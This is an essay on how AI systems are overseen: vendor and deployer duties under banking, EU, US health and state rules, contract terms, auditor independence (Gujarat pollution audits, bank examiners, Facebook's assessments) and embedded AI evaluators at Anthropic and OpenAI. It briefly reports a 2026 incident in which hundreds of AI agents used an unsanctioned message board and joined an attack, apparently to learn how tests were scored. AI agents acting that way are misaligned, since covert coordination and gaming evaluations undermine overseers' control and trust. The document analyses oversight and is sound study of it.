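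In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve still describes monitoring a vendor's model and comparing its output with real outcomes as sound practice for banks, and accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. It no longer mentions vendors monitoring their own models or disclosing the results, and it has dropped the advice to have a plan for losing the vendor.

The supervisors addressed both documents to banks, so neither could bind a vendor. But a bank's purchasing manager could show a reluctant supplier the 2011 text and say that the bank's examiners expected this information. A large bank can probably still insist on getting it, but a small one has lost a useful argument.

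### Legal duties and when they start

The EU's AI Act divides the work more explicitly, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system according to its instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk, they must suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the vendor to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime.

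The vendor may depend on deployers for its data, but it also writes the instructions that guide their monitoring. If the vendor instructs a hospital to check only that alerts are appearing on screen, neither will learn about the patients the model missed. A careful hospital would also compare the alerts with its patients' diagnoses.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires vendors to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A vendor can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the vendor can't be reached, the deployer must report the incident instead. Draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* treats a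 vendor as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a missed case of sepsis would normally fall under medical-device law.

Much of this doesn't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far. The postponement doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73, but it covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the two articles probably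 have little practical effect yet.

Hospitals seem to need the extra time the delay gives them. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for their new obligations. But the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu exempts systems already on the market when the rules start unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving an old model unchanged, and more than 100 organizations kept Epic's old model even without that incentive.

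American rules are less complete. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers of certified health software have had to give hospitals a "model card" for each predictive tool, covering its intended use, known risks, training data and outside validation. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the health department's technology office (ONC) proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on developers. ONC has since finished the rule, and its *HTI-5 Final Rule* links to a table of the requirements it removed or revised. A hospital should check the table before relying on a card, or ask for the same information in its contract. A card could have shown the Houston hospitals that Epic had developed the model on different patients, but not how well it worked on theirs.

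The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of AI that counts as a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effect they may have. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Fixes can then reach patients faster, which might matter a great deal if a model is missing cases. But the FDA authorizes one plan for all hospitals, and an update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at one of them.

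Two state laws cover developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The reports go to state officials rather than customers, and the laws deal with disasters, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. If an update makes a chatbot misquote a returns policy in 500 shops, neither law requires the developer to tell the shops.

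### When the vendor can change the model overnight

A hospital can still be using Epic's old sepsis model years after a better one comes out. The retailer's language model, by contrast, runs on the developer's computers, so an update reaches all the developer's customers at once, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one.

Developers often let customers choose a fixed, dated version of a model. This helps, but changes to the software around a model can alter its behavior while the weights stay the same, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. The retailer therefore needs to repeat its launch test regularly, with enough questions to detect a change. Suppose 50 of its 400 questions are about refunds, and an update raises the share of wrong refund answers from 2 to 6 percent. About one time in five, the test will still show no more than one refund error, the number expected before the update.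 With 500 refund questions, the retailer would almost certainly notice the increase.

The developer will eventually retire a fixed version, and the retailer then has to test a replacement on the developer's schedule, perhaps in the weeks before Christmas. The retailer also loses the chance to investigate old mistakes. If a customer sues in November over a refund promised in June, after that version is retired, the engineer can no longer put the same question to the same model.

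The retailer can save every question and answer if its own software passes them to the model. A shop that rents a complete chatbot may have only the vendor's dashboard, which might show average ratings and response times but not the conversations. To check the vendor's work, the shop would have to ask the vendor for them. The EU's rule on keeping logs for six months applies to a deployer only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

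### What to put in the contract

For something like a refund assistant, the law leaves most of this to the contract.

| Problem | Term that would help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's test results may not apply locally | A trial on the deployer's own cases before it pays in full | Someone has to label the right answers |
| One threshold doesn't suit everyone | The right to change settings, with help from the vendor | The deployer must choose between missed cases and false alarms |
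| The model changes without warning | Thirty days' notice, a fixed version and a way back to the old one | Urgent security repairs can't wait |
| The vendor retires a version | A minimum lifetime, and a period when both versions run | Testing still costs money |
| The vendor holds the logs | Full copies, with the model version and settings for each answer | Someone must read them, and protect customers' privacy |
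| Another customer finds a fault | A warning to every affected customer within five days | The vendor decides who is affected |
| The deployer wants to stop | The right to suspend use without paying for it | Staff need another way to do the work |
| The results are embarrassing | Freedom to share them with regulators, researchers and other customers | Few deployers will bother to publish |
| The vendor closes or raises its prices | Help with moving, and data in a usable format | There may be no good alternative |

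The right to suspend the assistant without paying is easy to overlook. If the retailer has prepaid for a year of answers, the sales director will see switching it off as a waste of money as well as a loss of sales. A monthly price based on use would remove the prepayment as an excuse to keep it running.

Freedom to share test results helps organizations that didn't sign the contract. Hospitals considering Epic's model can read the Houston study because the researchers were free to publish it. A vendor might reasonably object that a careless test could damage its reputation. The contract could give the vendor two weeks to comment before publication, but the vendor shouldn't be able to block publication.

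A shop with one chatbot can't negotiate nine terms with a company that serves millions, so it will probably have to accept the standard contract. It can still consider the nine terms when choosing a vendor. Hospitals could ask for the same terms as a group, which would give even a small one some bargaining power. If a deployer can get only one or two of the terms, complete logs and the right to stop are probably the most useful, because with both it can find a fault and limit the damage without the vendor's help.

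### Would the vendor want to know?

A vendor that finds a fault in its model has to decide whether to tell its customers. A vendor with 200 customers who each pay $50,000 a year might expect 5 percent of them to leave if it announces the fault, which would cost it $500,000 a year. If it keeps quiet and someone else exposes the fault, it might expect to lose 20 percent, or $2 million a year. Considering only money, the vendor is better off keeping quiet if the chance of exposure is below one in four.

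Outside validation raises that chance, and contracts that forbid customers from sharing results lower it. The vendor could also avoid the choice by not looking very hard. Many vendors do better than this, out of professional pride or because they expect honesty to win them business. Epic's figures for its second version were close to what outsiders found. Still, the calculation is a reason to have someone besides the vendor check too.

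| Test | A vendor monitoring its own model | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the overseer? | The vendor's managers | Change vendors, if it can afford to |
| Who funds it? | The vendor, from sales of the model | Pay for some checks of its own |
| What can it see? | The model and its changes, but few local outcomes | Share outcomes, and keep its own records |
| What can it stop? | The model, for every customer | Switch off its own use |
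| Whom can it tell? | Customers and regulators, though it seldom has to | Require warnings in the contract |

The vendor is unusually well placed to stop a dangerous model, since it can withdraw the model from 700 hospitals in a day, which no hospital committee could do. But it may also withdraw a model that works well if it stops making money.

The deployer's main threat is to leave, but the vendor may not take it seriously. A hospital that dislikes its sepsis model may have bought it from the company that also supplies its software for patient records and prescriptions, and the dashboard it uses to check the model. Replacing these systems could take years, so the hospital has a strong reason to accept the vendor's explanation of any problem and keep the relationship friendly. Dependence doesn't always make hospitals careless, though. In Chang and colleagues' survey, hospitals that used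 the market leader's records software were more likely than others to test models for accuracy and bias, perhaps because they also tend to be larger and have more staff.

The retailer could probably replace its language model in a few weeks, although it would have to rewrite the prompt and repeat its tests. It can make the move easier by keeping its test questions, correct answers and conversation records in its own files. The retailer also needs a named owner on its own staff. The supplier's support desk may well be right that the model meets its specification, but the specification probably doesn't cover the retailer's particular concerns, such as opened blenders.

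## Do outside monitors stay independent of the companies they watch?

A company that sells a model may keep quiet about its faults, and customers who rely on the model may not be eager to look for them. Outside monitors have less to lose from reporting faults, but the company they monitor usually chooses them, pays them and decides what they may see. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

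### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution in its air and water, and files a report with the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. An audit firm can't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify a firm that files false reports.

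Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

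The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random for a new kind of audit.

| | Ordinary audit | New audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checks the readings? | Almost nobody | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeat one in five |
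| Does accuracy pay? | No | Yes, in the second year, when fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Toward the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers on unannounced visits to some of the plants with ordinary audits. At those plants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious to the regulator than the true figures would have. The new audits cut false reports of this kind by about 80 percent.

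The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

In the second year, 15 audit firms inspected both plants that had hired them and plants that hadn't, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't, so better auditors don't explain the change. The Gujarat auditors were capable of honesty when it no longer lost them business, although some psychologists had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

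### Why the four changes worked together

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. If nobody checks a well-paid auditor, a plant can still offer a bribe on top of the fee. An auditor who faces checks but needs the plant's business next year still gains from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor assigned by someone else can't do honest work if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests. The researchers do have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

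The reform changed three terms in the inequality for whether a monitor speaks up, r + pF ≥ kG. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool lowered k, the share of the plant's gain that could reach the auditor. The repeat measurements raised p, the chance of discovery, and the bonus raised r, the reward for honesty.

Rechecking even a modest share of readings can make cheating risky. If engineers have a one-in-five chance of rechecking each reading, and an auditor invents ten, there is an 89 percent chance that they will recheck at least one invented reading (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

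Pollution is easier to check than much of what an AI model does, because it has a legal limit and a second engineer can measure it ten days later with the same equipment. Two people would find it harder to agree on whether a chatbot flatters its users too much. The experiment also lasted only two years, and roughly three plants in ten filed no audit under either arrangement.

Credit ratings provide some evidence from richer countries. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

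### Examiners with desks at the bank

US supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks, where they can attend meetings and question staff. The banks can't choose or dismiss these examiners, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat's ordinary audits. The examiners can still come to see things the bank's way.

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and described excessive deference to banks, slow decisions by consensus and a fear of speaking up. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." His report stayed internal until the official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011.

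The New York Fed then recruited more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* reported on in September 2014. Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superior pressed her to change that finding. In another recording, the superior called one of Goldman's deals "legal but shady." The examiners questioned Goldman about the deal but did not stop it.

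The Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, partly because the Fed guidance she believed Goldman had breached was advisory, not a law or regulation. The court therefore didn't settle whether Segarra was right about Goldman. The recordings cover a single team, and Beim's interviews include no comparison with examiners who worked at a distance.

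*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares state and federal bank examiners under conditions closer to an experiment. Many US banks with state charters alternate between the two on a fixed schedule, so both groups rate the same banks under the same rules and neither chooses which banks it gets. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. Under them, banks also reported worse loan quality and held more capital, much as the Gujarat plants cut pollution once they expected accurate reports. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

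State examiners seemed to be more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that hopes of a job at the banks explained the leniency. An examiner who worries that a strict rating will cut lending in a struggling town has a decent motive, even if the bank benefits. Banning examiners from taking jobs at banks would not change that motive.

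### Facebook passes its assessment

A technology company can also satisfy an outside assessor while something is seriously wrong. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that took effect in 2012 required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the program for February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness".

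In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned from a newspaper that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the data might have covered up to 87 million people. The affair became a scandal only in March 2018.

PwC may have given its opinion in good faith. The app had collected much of the data before the assessment period began, and it isn't clear that anyone told PwC what Facebook had learned. An assessor who tests whether a company's stated controls are operating may never ask what other companies did with data they already had. An assessment that narrow was of little use to the people whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained.

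In a 2019 settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter oversight. Its outside assessor now had to gather and test evidence independently rather than rely mainly on what managers said. Facebook still paid the assessor, but because the FTC could approve or remove whoever held the job, the company could no longer replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one on its own.

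### Yearly audits under European law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audit in the year before or after it, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. After ten years, the company has to find a new auditor.

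If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations, or to explain why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information. This gives outsiders much more to read than Facebook's privacy assessments did.

Auditors still have a conflict of interest, because each platform picks its auditor and negotiates the fee. Under Gujarat's ordinary audit system, auditors faced a tighter limit of three years working for the same plant, but that didn't keep them honest. The comparison with Gujarat may be too harsh, though, because a global accounting firm has a reputation to protect and European auditors publish their conclusions.

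There is little research on the quality of these audits. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examined the legal rules and the growing audit industry. They warn that the big accounting firms may reduce difficult questions about algorithms to standard checklists, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could also weaken the work. They base this forecast on how the firms usually operate, not on a count of faults the firms missed. Nobody seems to have repeated a random sample of the platforms' audits to check the results. The European Commission could do so for a small fraction of what the audits cost.

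### What AI companies let outsiders see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms that required assessors to submit their work for the company's approval before publishing it. Results from unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay assessors regardless of their findings, though some declined the money.

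The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a weakness in outside monitoring, because the models responsible had not been released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught such an incident. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wanted outsiders to have the same access as employees. That September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised similar access.

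Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them like colleagues. Its other evaluators get less access.

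In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four groups of assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms vary, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published some of the clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve the staff it sends |
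| Pay | None for the assessment METR published in November, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Time | Ongoing | Six weeks, with a longer assessment intended for 2027 |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
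| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can say whether a redaction seems justified | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

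*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which at least lets readers see where it couldn't look. It will also give its complete findings, including any that OpenAI keeps from the public, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

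The other three groups have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type, setting its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers to help them make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

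Access to employees may matter as much as access to models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation with anyone who contacts them and isn't on the company's approved list. That rule would probably make an employee hesitate to report that a launch team ignored a warning.

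Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. But some facts, such as who pressed a reviewer to hurry, may be known only from conversations. If OpenAI won't confirm them, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The terms are also better than those of 2025, when OpenAI required its approval before publication. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

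### A critical report with missing evidence

METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of whether an embedded outsider will publish something its host dislikes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

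METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was fairly unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

Anthropic had little reason to object to this finding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been arguing that AI progress was accelerating and that companies should slow it down. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might be pleased to hear that its products were improving faster. So the estimate shows that METR could publish an alarming finding, but not that it could publish one Anthropic disliked.

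METR's comments on Anthropic's risk report are a better test of independence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

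METR could not have found the difference in wording without access to the private report. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. METR's criticism may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic may already have been planning the announcement.

METR had already criticized Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). It expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn, so it doesn't seem to have punished METR for the criticism. Gujarat's ordinary auditors, by contrast, had good reason to expect their clients to punish them for criticism.

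Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could accelerate its competitors. For this assessment, the company could redact anything that wasn't public, not only the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and its main conclusions about risk appeared in full.

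Redactions mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. By autumn METR was examining how one company does its research, which that company has strong commercial reasons to keep secret. An arrangement that works well for less sensitive topics may work less well for the most important ones.

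The British Parliament has run into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. If Anthropic refuses that too, fear of publication will explain little, though the company could still worry about leaks.

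Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a former partner or housemate at a client would generally have to stay off the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

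METR partly answers the first complaint by relying on donations, having a conflict-of-interest policy and promising to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Very few people know enough to examine an advanced AI company, and most of them will have friends who work at one. Those friendships are how the cultural capture Kwak describes would begin, and disclosing them doesn't change how anyone thinks. Gyges is right about revocation, because METR can embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it has lost access but can't demand to keep it.

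### Who should pick and pay the auditor?

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A yearly audit gives outsiders a right to return, which METR lacks at Anthropic. But if each developer hires and pays its own auditor, Illinois will be relying on the arrangement that worked so badly in Gujarat. The state could make reliable audits more likely, without much expense, by having a different team repeat a random part of each one.

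A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give companies a stronger reason to listen to the evaluators, because ignoring a warning could become expensive in court.

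Government evaluators would not depend on the company for their jobs, but they might still become deferential to it, as New York Fed examiners did to the banks they supervised, especially if they spent years in the same office with engineers they admired. A new administration could also change the evaluators' mission, as one did with the US AI Safety Institute.

A compromise based on the Gujarat example would keep private auditors. A regulator could charge every large developer a fee, put the money in a common pool and assign each developer an auditor from an approved list. The fee would have to be high enough to pay for thorough audits, and a second auditor would repeat a sample of the work. The developer could object to an auditor on security grounds, but only with a written reason that the regulator accepts.

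The main difficulty with random assignment is that there would be few auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and a test that any of them could perform. If only five organizations can examine an advanced AI laboratory, and three already work with it, random assignment doesn't achieve much. The same few auditors would also keep meeting the same companies, which could reward them later for leniency. Pooled money could help by paying new auditors to train before anyone needs them.

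A government-run pool would be excessive for a small deployer like the retailer. The retailer's board could get some of the benefit by choosing the auditor itself, paying from its own budget and receiving the report before the sales director does.

### Why a monitor cannot be the owner

An outside monitor can discover that the refund assistant is wrong 9 percent of the time, but the web team still has to correct the prompt. In Gujarat the auditors only measured the pollution, and it was up to the plants to reduce it. They had a reason to, because the regulator could fine them, close them or have their electricity cut off. Even honest audits would probably have achieved little if nobody had acted on them.

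Outside monitors also tend to find faults late. The retailer's assistant gives about 180 wrong refund answers a week. If an auditor visits once a year and the fault begins on a random date, it will run for an average of 26 weeks before the next visit and produce almost 4,700 wrong answers, unless someone inside notices first.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, shows how much an outsider can piece together afterwards. METR could see enough of the agents' activity and reasoning to report that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It could also publish its view of their main motive, which seemed to be finding out how the tests were scored. An outside account was valuable because OpenAI had an interest in how the public understood the attack. But METR was examining records after the attack, and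 only OpenAI's own staff could have stopped the tests in June.

A company could give its monitor more power, such as the right to switch off a model. That may be sensible in an emergency, but the monitor would have to know which customers rely on the model, what will replace it and when it is safe to restart. If the monitor also chose the fixes, it would soon be judging its own decisions. Goodfire may help OpenAI a great deal by working with its researchers to repair models, but someone else should then assess the repairs.

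The owner therefore must be someone inside the company who can answer the monitor's report by a fixed date, much as European platforms must answer their auditors within a month. At the retailer, an outsider could pull 200 refund conversations at random every quarter and compare them with the analyst's weekly figures. The board would learn whether the analyst was counting properly and whether the sales director had passed on the bad news, but it would still need to name someone to turn off the refund answers.
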